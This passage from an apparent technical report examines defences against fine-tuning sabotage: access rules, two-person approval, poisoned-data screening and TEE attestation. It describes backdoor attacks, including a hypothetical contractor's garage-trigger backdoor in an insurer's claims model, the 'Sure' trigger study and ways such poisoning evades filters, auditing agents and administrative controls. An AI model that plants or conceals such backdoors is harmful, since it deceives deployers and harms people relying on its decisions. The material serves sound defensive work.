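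A provider that keeps its fine-tuning service has to choose its customers. OpenAI chose them by past use when it cut off access in May and July. This spares the customers who would lose most from a sudden closure but doesn't test whether anyone is trustworthy. A provider worried about sabotage could verify each customer's identity and require a contract, so that customers have something to lose and an investigator can later trace a job to them. Microsoft requires a subscription to Azure, its cloud service, but anyone can create one for free, so this requirement alone is a weak filter.

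Even strict vetting checks the organisation, not the person who submits the fine-tuning job. In the hypothetical insurer's case, the provider would find a real company that needs a claims model. The contractor works for that company and would submit his job from its account.

### Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, but its rules for them differ from OpenAI's. In a February 2026 post on Microsoft's blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) wrote that current customers could keep fine-tuning those two models for longer. OpenAI will remove these versions from its own service in January. Microsoft had also announced in 2025 that it would keep serving customers' tuned models after the base model is retired, whereas OpenAI switches off both on the same day.

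Microsoft's policy gives a deployer more time before it must replace a working model, but it also lengthens the period in which someone could tamper with the stored weights. Under such a policy, fine-tuning may continue after a model's developer stops offering it, if another company hosts the model under its own rules.

Google and Amazon were also still selling fine-tuning when OpenAI began withdrawing it. Sawers reported in May 2026 that business customers could tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI, and Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent. Anthropic develops Claude, but customers tune it on Bedrock through an Amazon account, so they have to set their rules on who may start a fine-tuning job in Amazon's system.

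### Which models and which methods

A provider can open some models to fine-tuning and keep others closed. In May 2026, when GPT-5.5 was already on sale, a user in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that the only models customers could train were versions of GPT-4.1, using example answers, and o4-mini, using reinforcement learning, in which a scoring program rewards good outputs. There is a clear safety argument for keeping the most capable models closed, whether or not it was OpenAI's reason. A weaker model can do less harm if a customer trains away its refusals.

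The argument is much less persuasive for backdoors. A model needs no advanced ability to recommend payment when a letter mentions a certain garage, and Cui and colleagues planted lasting backdoors in a model with only half a billion parameters. A weak model can do serious damage if its deployer lets it approve payments.

The provider must also decide whether a new job may start from a model that a customer has already tuned. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, allows this, so a customer can add this year's data without repeating last year's training. But a backdoor from the first job may survive the second, and someone who reviews only the second training file will find nothing wrong with it. Approval therefore has to cover every earlier job, back to the base model.

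A provider can limit what a customer changes by restricting the fine-tuning method. Microsoft, for example, uses LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. If the provider keeps these weights in a separate adapter, it can remove the customer's change without touching the base model. This makes a harmful fine-tuning job easier to undo but does not prevent one. Souly and colleagues' backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo worked even though OpenAI's service probably has the same restriction.

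The provider could also cap the learning rate. The same experiments suggest that a low cap could force an attacker to submit more than four times as many bad examples. This would give a screener more to find, but an attacker could still easily write the 90 or so needed. Limiting file size would achieve even less. OpenAI accepts files with as few as ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100, so a limit that allows useful fine-tuning would also leave room for a backdoor.

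### Who may approve a job

To start a fine-tuning job on OpenAI's platform, a customer uploads a file of examples and sends one short request that names the file and a base model. The request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. If a company using the platform adds no rules of its own, anyone who has a key with permission to start jobs can prepare the data, start the training and use the resulting model without any colleague knowing.

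Separating roles means dividing these powers so that no single person or program can control a change from drafting the data to releasing the model to the public. The insurer might divide them as follows.

| Role | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparer | Write the training file | Start a job |
| Submitter | Propose a job with a named file, base model and settings | Approve that job |
| Approver | Accept or refuse the proposal | Edit the file or the settings |
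| Training program | Read the approved inputs and save results in a store for candidates | Write to the store for released models |
| Releaser | Copy a tested candidate into the release store | Start or alter a training job |
| Serving program | Read the release store | Write to either store |

The division between training and release matters most. People who train models need to experiment, so it is normal for the store of candidate models to change every hour. The release store should change rarely, so each change there deserves attention. If the training program could write to both stores, a model from a poisoned job would reach the insurer's staff as soon as the job finished.

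Under two-person approval, the system refuses to run a fine-tuning job until someone other than the submitter accepts it. The approval must specify the hash of the training file, the base model, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. If the approver accepts only "the March claims job", the submitter can change the file afterwards. Including the hash prevents this, because any edit to the file invalidates the approval and the system then requires a new one.

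The weakness of this control is that the second person may not check the file closely enough. An approver who reads 50 of the 2,048 claims, chosen at random, has about a 63 per cent chance of opening at least one of the 40 false ones, and one who reads 100 has about an 87 per cent chance. But the false claims read like ordinary letters about car repairs, so the approver would also have to notice that a claim marked for payment should have gone to an assessor. A busy manager with a hundred letters to read may miss this. Automatic screening of the file can help, but it has its own failures.

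Requiring two approvals offers less protection when one administrator can reset both approvers' passwords or give a single account both roles, as is the case in many companies. If an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of stealing each approver's password, the chance of stealing both is 1 in 10,000 only if the thefts are independent, and a shared administrator means they are not. The two-approval rule needs to cover changes to the approval system itself, or that administrator can bypass it alone.

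Short-lived credentials limit the damage from stolen keys. An ordinary API key may work for years, and employees tend to copy it into programs, notebooks and messages. With short-lived credentials, the training program asks an identity service for access when an approved job is ready to start. The service checks the approval and issues a credential that can only read one training file and write to one folder. It expires after, say, an hour, so a thief who finds it in a log the next day cannot use it.

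An hour is still enough time for an attacker who is already inside to fine-tune a model. A job like the insurer's can take about a minute, and the sample job in OpenAI's guide finished about 15 minutes after it was created. Expiry limits how long a stolen credential stays useful, but the narrow permissions do more to limit the damage, since a credential that can write only to a candidate folder cannot replace the released model. However, an attacker who controls the identity service can keep issuing new credentials.

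### Who may write to the weight store

The rules on jobs would not stop a direct edit like Zeng and colleagues', which needs only permission to write to the stored weights. The most permissive policy lets every engineer write to them, which makes repairs quick when something breaks at night. A stricter policy lets only the release program do so, and the program copies a candidate model only after two people have approved it. Engineers can then read the released weights but not change them.

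The store can also block overwriting. Each release then gets a new name, and replacing a model means pointing the serving program at a different file. Any replacement shows up as a change of version, and the insurer can return to the previous model in minutes. But the pointer now needs as much protection as the files, because someone who cannot alter version 7 can still add their own version 8, if the store accepts it, and point the service at that.

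Every such rule is enforced by software that somebody administers. The storage administrator in the insurer's case may be able to switch off the ban on overwriting, change the file and switch the ban back on. Keeping the access log on a system the administrator doesn't control would at least preserve a record. Preventing the change from taking effect requires a safeguard the administrator doesn't control, such as trusted hardware that releases a key only to approved software, or a serving program that checks a signature each time it loads the weights.

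### Who may put a checkpoint or an adapter into service

One training job can produce several usable models. OpenAI saves a full checkpoint at the end of each pass over the data and keeps those from the last three passes. A customer can call any of them by name, so an earlier checkpoint is available if the last one has memorised the examples instead of learning from them. But "the model from job 12" can then refer to any of three sets of weights. If the insurer tests the third and an employee puts the second into service, the test results don't apply to the model in use. The releaser should therefore approve one checkpoint by its exact identifier or, where the company holds the file, by its hash.

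Adapters need their own rule, because some serving programs can load one while the base model is running. *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026), from Red Hat, a company that sells software for running AI models, describes how this works in vLLM, a widely used serving program. vLLM turns this off by default, and a comment in its code warns developers to enable it only for local development. It still gets enabled in live systems when a team copies its test configuration. Anyone who can reach the server's interface can then add an adapter, use it and remove it, and a later check of the base model's file would not detect this.

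Red Hat's main remedy is to keep the setting off and to list the approved adapters in the configuration that the server reads when it starts. Adding one then requires a restart and a change to a file that colleagues can review. The company also recommends the following steps:

- Block any deployment that has the setting switched on, because a warning alone lets it run.
- Accept network requests only from the gateway that checks users' identities.
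- Keep adapters in a private store and identify each by its hash, so that a change to a public copy cannot enter the service unnoticed.
- Test each adapter with prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour before moving it from the test system to the live one.

These recommendations come from a vendor whose products implement them, but most would work with other software. The sample configuration also shows how easily a team could get the details wrong. A comment describes the adapter as pinned to its hash, but the configuration points to a folder with a version number in its name, which doesn't fix the folder's contents. Unless another part of the system checks the hash, anyone who can write to the folder can replace the adapter and wait for a restart to load the replacement.

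A provider with many customers also has to keep each tuned model separate from the others. If the customers share one base model, the server should decide which adapters a request may use from the caller's verified account, not from the model name in the request. On OpenAI's platform a tuned model's name includes the name of the organisation, but this doesn't prove that the caller belongs to it, because anyone who learns the model's name can type it. Separate storage folders and encryption keys for each customer add further protection.

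This isolation prevents a backdoor in one customer's adapter from affecting another customer's answers. It does not protect the insurer's own staff from any backdoor the contractor planted in the insurer's adapter. It also offers no protection if someone alters the shared base model, because every customer uses it. Giving each customer a separate full copy of the model would reduce that risk but use much more memory.

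### Models that anyone can download

None of these rules can stop someone from fine-tuning a model they have downloaded. The file and the training program are both on their own computer, so the job never passes through a server that could block it. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer can enforce it only in court and only against people it can find. Access rules still let the deployer of an open-weight model control which copy enters its own systems.

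Some researchers have tried to build the resistance into the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained models against simulated attackers. At each stage, their program makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would. It then adjusts the original weights θ to reduce

λ₁ × L_resist(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

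The first term is small when the model still lacks the harmful ability after the attack. The second is small when the model remains good at ordinary tasks. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms. The researchers reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

Later tests weakened that result. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) found that small changes to an attack, such as a different random order of the training data, could defeat defences that had looked strong. A defender can simulate only some attacks, and an attacker can try many settings until one works.

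Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier defences had. This is plausibly because fine-tuning can quickly undo a refusal but has to teach missing knowledge from scratch. The models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

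These methods protect against the return of a particular harmful ability, but a backdoor may not need one. The garage rule relies only on abilities the insurer wants the model to learn, namely reading a letter and recommending payment. Making the model resist all fine-tuning would block the rule, but it would also prevent the insurer from teaching the model to handle claims. Resistant weights also cannot prevent an intruder from replacing the whole file with a different model.

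### Tampering in RAND's security levels and the EU AI Act

The best-known scale for protecting model weights deals mainly with theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers a company could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 adds professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 adds criminal groups and insiders, level 4 adds the ordinary operations of the most capable state agencies, and level 5 adds those agencies' highest-priority operations.

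Many defences against theft, such as limiting who can reach the weights and how many copies exist, also hinder tampering. But some do not. A limit on outgoing data could delay the theft of a 16-gigabyte model by days, but it would not affect a saboteur, who may need to make only a small change, such as an edit to seven neurons. With an open-weight model like the insurer's, nobody needs to steal the base model because anyone can download it, but an altered copy could still cost the insurer a great deal. A company's RAND level is therefore only indirect evidence of how well it prevents unauthorised changes.

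Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pre-trained components, which the Act calls data poisoning and model poisoning. It lists attacks on confidentiality separately. The contractor is arguably not an "unauthorised third party", since he has permission to prepare the file, but his false claims are still data poisoning. The article leaves the choice of controls open and does not mention two-person approval or signed weights.

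These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The listed insurance uses are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. The insurer's model sorts car repair claims, which is not one of these uses, so Article 15 may never apply to it.

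## Screening fine-tuning jobs for poisoned data

A customer who is permitted to fine-tune a model can still submit harmful data, so the provider also has to examine the job itself. It can filter the training file, limit the training settings, test the tuned model before release and monitor how people use it afterwards. Openly harmful data is the easiest to catch, because both the examples and the resulting model look bad. A backdoor is harder to catch, because its examples may look ordinary and tests that lack the trigger won't reveal it.

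### Filters that read one example at a time

The simplest filter passes each training example to a moderation model, which scores text for violence, crime and similar content, and removes the examples that score too high. This works on a file of bomb-making instructions. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran the data for eight known fine-tuning attacks through OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged nothing for most of them. It flagged the most in two files built on HelpSteer, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, but it flags about 11 per cent of HelpSteer even when no adversarial examples have been added. In one of the two files, 1 per cent of the examples were adversarial, and the service flagged none of them.

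Research has shown that an attacker can spread harmful training across examples that each pass review. A filter that judges each example separately will miss this attack, no matter how accurate its judgments are.

The contractor in the insurer's case can get past a filter even more easily, because his false claims contain nothing harmful for it to find. The insurer can do better by looking up each training claim in its own records. The contractor's 40 invented claims would have no matching entry, unless he can also write to the claims system.

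Any such check applies only to the file that someone screened, so the insurer still needs proof that the run used that file.

### A backdoor taught with the word "Sure"

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) tested how harmless the answers in a poisoned file can look. Each file contained mostly ordinary instructions. A few examples paired a harmful question and a one-word trigger with the answer "Sure", and no answer in the file contained harmful text. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on files of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. They then asked each model 100 new harmful questions that the original model had refused.

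Once a file held more than about 50 poisoned examples, the models began nearly every triggered answer with "Sure", and 60 to 80 per cent of the answers gave harmful content. Without the trigger, the smaller model gave harmful answers less than 15 per cent of the time. The size of the file made little difference, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments. GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to answer "Sure", but it then stopped writing, so it almost never gave harmful answers. A provider could not have predicted from the data alone which models would develop a dangerous backdoor.

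The study is good evidence against filters that check only the answers, but weaker evidence against filters that also check the questions, since the poisoned questions were openly harmful. But these stricter filters would also flag legitimate safety data, which pairs harmful questions with refusals. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with no harmful questions in the file. The models still learned to answer "Sure", but this took about 150 poisoned examples, and the smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to only about 20 per cent of questions with the trigger, against 5 per cent without it. So an attacker who has to get past a stricter filter may end up with a weaker backdoor.

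The researchers suggest looking for patterns across the file, such as the same one-word answer to many different questions, or a word that keeps appearing at the end of questions. An attacker could use several triggers to make the repeated word harder to spot. The check for identical answers would be useless to the insurer, because every honest claim in its file also ends in one of two recommendations.

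### Filters that look for unusual examples

A filter can also search for examples that differ statistically from the rest. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that detect anomalies in text, and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Poisoned examples made up about 2 per cent of the data, and most configurations found none of them.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, got much better results by measuring how each example would change the model. Their program computes the gradient that one example produces in the model's output layer. This gradient is a matrix, and a standard calculation splits it into separate directions, each with a strength. The program takes the 16 largest strengths and divides each by their total, which gives p₁ to p₁₆. The example's score is then

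H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16

H is close to 0 if one direction dominates and equals 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples tend to score higher. The researchers attribute this to the examples teaching the ordinary task and the response to the trigger at once, which spreads the gradient over more directions. The program sets its cut-off at the dip between the low and high scores, or at 0.7 if it finds no clear dip.

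In tests on four question-answering datasets, GradSentry found every poisoned example from four kinds of attack, including one whose trigger was a biblical writing style. It did so whether they made up 1 or 90 per cent of the file. It also caught every example from an attack that the researchers had adapted to evade it. On files with no poison, it wrongly removed 2.8 per cent of examples on average, but the rate was 10.6 per cent for one dataset and below 1 per cent for the other three. Screening each example took 20 to 50 milliseconds with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, screening the insurer's 2,048 claims would take 41 to 102 seconds, roughly as long as the training.

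These results may not carry over to the garage rule. All four attacks taught the model to add the same malicious link to its answers, and no honest example contained that link. The contractor's false claims end in a recommendation to pay, as many honest claims do, so their gradients may look much more normal.

### Limits on the training settings

A provider can refuse or review jobs with unusual settings. It can limit the number of passes over the data as well as the learning rate. Three of the eight attacks in Egler and colleagues' study used ten passes, while none of the five harmless jobs used more than three. Reviewing every job with more than three passes would have flagged those three attacks and none of the harmless jobs.

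The same rule would have missed the study's backdoor, which needed only one pass over the training data. Tan and colleagues also trained their Llama models for a single pass and left GPT-3.5-turbo on OpenAI's default schedule. Screeners can inspect jobs with unusual settings more closely, but they can't take ordinary settings as evidence that a job is safe.

### Comparing the tuned model with its base

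After training, the provider can compare the fine-tuned model with its base model. Any behaviour both models share did not come from the customer's job, so the comparison narrows the search for backdoors.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares the two models' internal states, the numbers that a model computes as it reads a prompt. The method filters out differences that reflect writing style and measures what remains. The main tests fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter model on medical examples, some of which gave harmful advice. The internal comparison separated harmful jobs from clean ones when 1 per cent of the examples were harmful, with an alarm threshold set to keep false positives below 2.5 per cent. A method that searched the model's written answers found nothing until harmful examples made up 7.5 per cent of the file.

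The method did worse when the job trained only a small adapter. In that case, a contaminated model scored higher than a clean one 82 to 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Commercial services often train small adapters, so this figure is probably more relevant to providers. The harmful advice also was not tied to a trigger, so the test does not show that the method can find a backdoor using ordinary prompts.

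*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses only the outputs of the base and fine-tuned models. The method gives both models 4,229 prompts from 141 tasks and picks the three tasks on which their next-token predictions differ most. It then samples full answers and raises an alarm if a phrase appears in at least 60 per cent of the tuned model's answers to a task and in none of the base model's. The researchers tested it on 216 models poisoned to insert chosen content whenever they did a particular task, such as writing verse. They report few false positives, and better detection where the attack was more successful.

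This approach works only if one of the prompts given to the model activates the planted behaviour. A long list of tasks has a good chance of doing so when the trigger is a whole task, but no standard list includes a trigger as specific as a letter about Larkspur Garage, bay nine. Even if one did, the base model also sometimes recommends payment, so the recommendation would not count as a new phrase. Scanners that examine the weights do not need the trigger, though Khilar's needs about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model for comparison.

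### An agent that audits the whole job

Testers can use the training file to choose which prompts to try on the model, so *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends combining audits of the data with audits of the model in most cases. Li and colleagues found that a defence built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another, which is another reason to combine checks.

Egler and colleagues gave this combined task to an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools over many steps. Their agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. It could read single training examples, request a summary of the whole file, question the base and tuned models side by side, and run its own Python code. It could also test the models with 330 harmful requests and adapt them to the suspected attack, for example by adding a possible trigger. Finally, it gave the fine-tuning job a risk score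 from 0 to 10.

The eight attacks were all ones that the researchers had confirmed to work on OpenAI's models:

- Two made the model obey harmful requests that came with a particular system prompt.
- Two hid harmful content in a code.
- One buried a few adversarial examples in ordinary data.
- Two used insecure program code to make the model misbehave more widely, and one of these put the behaviour behind a trigger.
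- One used data that looked like meaningless lists of numbers.

Two of the five harmless jobs used general instruction sets, and the other three used questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. For each set of tools, the agent audited every job 20 times, giving 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless jobs. The table gives the percentage of attack audits that the agent flagged at three false-positive rates.

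| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Training examples only | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Training examples, questions to both models, adapted requests | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| The same, plus file summary and Python | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

The main result is a 56.2 per cent detection rate at 1 per cent false positives, achieved by flagging scores of 9 or 10. At that threshold, every attack was caught at least once, but the agent missed the attack in 70 of the 160 audits. It did worst on the lists of numbers. It also struggled with one of the two codes, which required tracking the order of words over long passages. It usually overlooked the few adversarial examples mixed into ordinary data until it could request a summary of the whole file.

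The backdoor received some of the highest risk scores. In one audit, the agent identified the trigger, a conspicuous marker at the start of the user's message, and reported that this marker switched off the model's safety training. The garage rule would be a harder test. Its trigger looks like part of an ordinary letter, and the agent is told mainly to check whether the model refuses harmful requests, which the garage rule does not affect. Egler and colleagues expect that the agent could miss triggers based on meaning. They also suspect that it recognised their backdoor partly because its training included papers about such attacks.

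Some of the agent's false alarms had a real cause. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. In the protein job, the agent mistook the training data for false medical information.

Egler and colleagues repeated the audit, with ten agents auditing each job and an eleventh studying their reports and investigating further. When the agents had access only to the training examples and the two models, this raised the detection rate without false positives from 5.6 to 49.4 per cent.

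### What the rates mean for 10,000 jobs

Suppose the insurer's provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a year and uses the agent on all of them. If s is the share of jobs that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then the share of flags that are right is

s × d / (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

Nobody knows s, so the table tries three values, with d at 56.2 per cent and f at 1 per cent.

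| Malicious jobs | Malicious jobs flagged | Honest jobs flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right | Malicious jobs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 6 | 100 | 106 | 5% | 4 |
| 100 (1%) | 56 | 99 | 155 | 36% | 44 |
| 500 (5%) | 281 | 95 | 376 | 75% | 219 |

If 1 per cent of jobs are malicious, almost two-thirds of flagged jobs come from honest customers, and 44 malicious jobs still get through. Attacks on a real service are probably rarer than that, which would make an even larger share of the flags false.

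The false-positive rate is also uncertain. The 1 per cent figure comes from one false alarm in 100 audits, which covered only five different jobs, and the researchers set the cut-off using the same audits. If the true rate were 5 per cent, the provider would flag 495 honest jobs instead of 99, and only about 10 per cent of its flags would be right. The 56.2 per cent detection rate gives each of the eight attacks equal weight, but real attackers would favour the ones that the agent misses most often.

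A malicious customer may also try again after a job is refused. If each attempt had an independent 56.2 per cent chance of detection, there would be an 82 per cent chance that at least one of three attempts went undetected. The provider therefore needs to investigate or suspend the account after a flag, rather than only refuse the job.

### Human review or refusal

An audit that used the training examples and put questions to both models cost only about $1, while the fine-tuning jobs in the study cost $120 on average. Audits with more tools cost more. Auditing 10,000 jobs would cost the provider at least $10,000, and it would then have to decide what to do with the flagged jobs.

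In the middle row of the table, 155 jobs are flagged, and 99 of them are honest. If a skilled reviewer costs $150 per flagged job, reviewing them all would cost about $23,000. Refusing them all would lose about $12,000 in fees, at $120 per honest job. On these numbers, review is cheaper only if it costs less than about $77 a job. But a refused customer may also take the rest of its business elsewhere. If each wrongful refusal cost the provider $1,000, refusing every flagged job would cost $99,000, and review would clearly be better.

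Review also causes delays and reduces privacy. A job that trains in a minute might wait a day for a reviewer, and the reviewer would have to read the insurer's claim letters, which contain personal details.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes a compromise with two cut-offs. The provider rejects jobs that score above the higher one and reviews those that fall between the two. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs are malicious, the agent's results with three tools suggest that the higher cut-off, which produced no false positives in the study, would catch about 45 of them. Setting the lower cut-off at a 5 per cent false-positive rate would send about 507 more jobs to review, of which only about 12 would be malicious. At $150 a review, each additional attack would cost over $6,000 to find. That could be worth spending to protect a model that approves large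 payments, but probably not one that drafts marketing emails.

### Monitoring the model in use

The provider can keep checking after release, when an attacker has to use the trigger. Zhao and colleagues tested two such defences alongside GradSentry. ONION removes words that look out of place from each input before the model reads it. With ONION, the backdoors still worked more than 80 per cent of the time in 11 of 16 tests, and the biblical style passed through almost unchanged because it contains no single odd word. CleanGen, which acts as the model writes its answer, cut the success rate to 0.3 per cent or less in every test. But it lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary questions by between 11 and 53 percentage points, so few deployers would accept it.

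Tan and colleagues suggest a narrower check that affects fewer answers. It runs a second safety test only when a model starts its reply to a risky request with a word such as "Sure". This would require some extra computation for each suspicious reply, and an attacker could train the model to use a different opening word.

None of these checks would flag a recommendation to pay a car repair claim as an attack. The insurer could instead compare the model's decisions across garages and send a random sample of approved claims to human assessors. A garage whose claims the model never refers would stand out after a few dozen claims, but by then the insurer might already have paid most of them.

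## Fine-tuning inside a trusted execution environment

A provider can screen one training file and then train on another, and the customer ordinarily has no way to find out. Running the job inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer, gives the customer evidence of which program ran. The customer can also encrypt the training data and weights, then release the key only to a machine whose attestation shows that it is running the approved program.

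### How a distant customer checks a machine

On an ordinary rented computer, the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides one computer between several customers) can read and change everything in a program's memory. Inside a TEE, the processor encrypts the memory with keys that neither of them holds. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the hardware also detects attempts to corrupt this memory or put back an older copy. If an employee of the insurer's provider tried to write 40 false claims into this memory during training, the attempt should cause an error instead of creating a backdoor.

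The customer still needs to know which program the hardware is protecting. As the TEE starts, the machine hashes the code and settings that it loads, and this hash is the measurement. There are usually several parts, such as the firmware, the operating system and the training program, so the hardware can chain their hashes:

m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(part))

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can add to the chain but cannot set m to an arbitrary value. A modified operating system therefore changes m, and nothing that loads afterwards can restore the expected value.

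The measurement has to reach the customer intact even though the provider controls the network, so the hardware signs it with a secret key whose certificate can be traced to the manufacturer. NVIDIA, which makes many of the GPUs (graphics processors) used in AI training, fuses a signing key into each GPU at the factory and never exposes the key to software, according to its July 2026 post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The signed report also contains a nonce, a random number that the customer has just chosen. Without the nonce, the provider could run the right program once, keep the report and send it again months later while running something else.

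The customer's software, called the verifier, checks that the signature traces back to a certificate the manufacturer has not revoked, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurement matches the expected value. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes passing these checks as evidence that the machine launched with the approved software in a genuine TEE. The strength of that evidence depends on the hardware, the manufacturer's attestation service and an up-to-date list of expected values. If the list is out of date, a version with a known security flaw may still pass.

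The insurer, or an auditor it trusts, also has to read the training program's source code, build the program and work out the expected measurement independently. If the provider writes the program and supplies the expected measurement, a match shows only that the provider ran its own program.

### Enclaves, virtual machines and GPUs

TEEs differ in how much software they enclose. Intel's SGX protects a single process, so the customer has to trust very little code. Difficult development, limited compatibility and slow performance held SGX back, according to *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026). Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. An existing training program can run in a confidential virtual machine without changes, but a flaw anywhere in that larger body of software could affect the job.

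Schambach and colleagues describe a weakness in clouds that use Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs across many computers. An administrator can use a standard command to open a fully privileged session inside a running confidential virtual machine. Doing so does not change the measurement taken at launch, which was correct. Their main concern is that the administrator could read secrets, but someone with the same access might also alter a training file after the machine has decrypted it.

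Their system, EnclaveX, adds a second check inside the virtual machine. A module in the operating system's kernel measures the AI program, and the program receives its keys only if this measurement is also correct. EnclaveX also disables memory dumps so that the administrator can't use them to copy the program's memory. For a fine-tuning job, the designers could go further and leave remote sessions out of the measured software.

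Most of the training happens on GPUs, so protecting the CPU is not enough. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how NVIDIA extends the protection to two generations of its GPUs. The GPU starts only with firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The GPU and its driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, then establish a secret session key. They exchange data through "bounce buffers", areas of shared memory that the provider can read but that hold only encrypted data. Each message carries a tag that reveals any change, and both sides count messages so that a resent message will not decrypt.

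The GPU produces its own attestation report. Schambach and colleagues set out the steps for the Hopper generation:

1. The verifier, inside the virtual machine, sends the GPU a nonce.
2. The GPU signs a report that contains the nonce and its measurements. It uses a key that it derived at start-up and certified with its built-in identity key.
3. The verifier checks the chain of certificates and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them.
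4. It downloads the reference values for that GPU's firmware and driver from NVIDIA and compares them with the report.

On the CPU side, a TDX virtual machine obtains a report from an Intel module on the host and passes it to a separate enclave, which signs it. The customer then has to combine the CPU and GPU results. If the insurer checked only the CPU's report, the genuine virtual machine might be sending its work to an unprotected GPU.

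EnclaveX links CPU and GPU attestation by making the GPU check part of the software that the CPU measures. The virtual machine attests the GPUs as it starts, then sends both sets of evidence to the service that holds the keys. NVIDIA also offers a remote service that checks the CPU and GPU evidence as one bundle. In both designs the check normally happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay later work.

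When several GPUs are used, the connections between them also need protection. Hopper's eight-GPU mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts both. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's protection covers basic physical attacks but not sophisticated ones. The protection also doesn't cover denial of service, since a provider can always switch the machine off.

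### Why attesting the code does not attest the weights

A launch measurement does not cover files that the program opens later. Suppose a serving program loads whatever checkpoint it finds in a folder called "claims-model". Its measurement is the same whether the folder holds the approved checkpoint or one with the garage backdoor. A training program that opens whatever dataset it finds has the same problem.

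*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) closes this gap for a model in service. When the approved program starts, it computes a single hash, h_M = SHA-256(θ), of the base model and its adapter together. The TEE then signs h_M together with a nonce from the verifier. Anyone who knows the expected hash can check that this exact model is loaded. Later statements about individual answers refer to the same h_M.

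The program must copy the weights into protected memory, then hash and use that copy. If it hashes the file on disk and reads the file again to load it, the provider can swap the file between the two reads. vLLM can also load another adapter later if an operator enables that setting. The program must refuse to do this, because h_M would no longer describe the model in use. The same requirements apply to the chat template.

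Another option is to put the expected hash in the settings that the hardware measures at launch. A request to run a different model then changes the measurement, so the ordinary attestation check fails. This is simpler for the verifier, but someone has to distribute a new expected measurement for every new model.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that TEEs alone cannot settle disputes about which data a training run used. This is true if the attestation report covers only the code. Most of the objection no longer applies if the measured program hashes the dataset, stops when the hash is wrong, and signs the hash along with the result. The customer still has to trust the hardware and whoever checked the program. A mathematical proof of the computation would remove the need to trust the hardware.

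### Releasing a key only to the approved job

Attestation can control access to a secret, such as the key to a model's encrypted weights. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which the provider stores the encrypted weights and a separate program, called a key broker, holds the key. The broker releases the key only after the machine has passed attestation. An administrator with a valid password can copy the encrypted file but can't read it, because the broker checks the software requesting the key as well as the person who started it.

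For fine-tuning, the broker's policy can describe the whole job. It lists:

- the measurements of the permitted virtual machine and training program, and the accepted GPU firmware
- the hash of the base model
- the hash of the training file
- the learning rate, the number of passes and the random seed
- the people who must sign the approval

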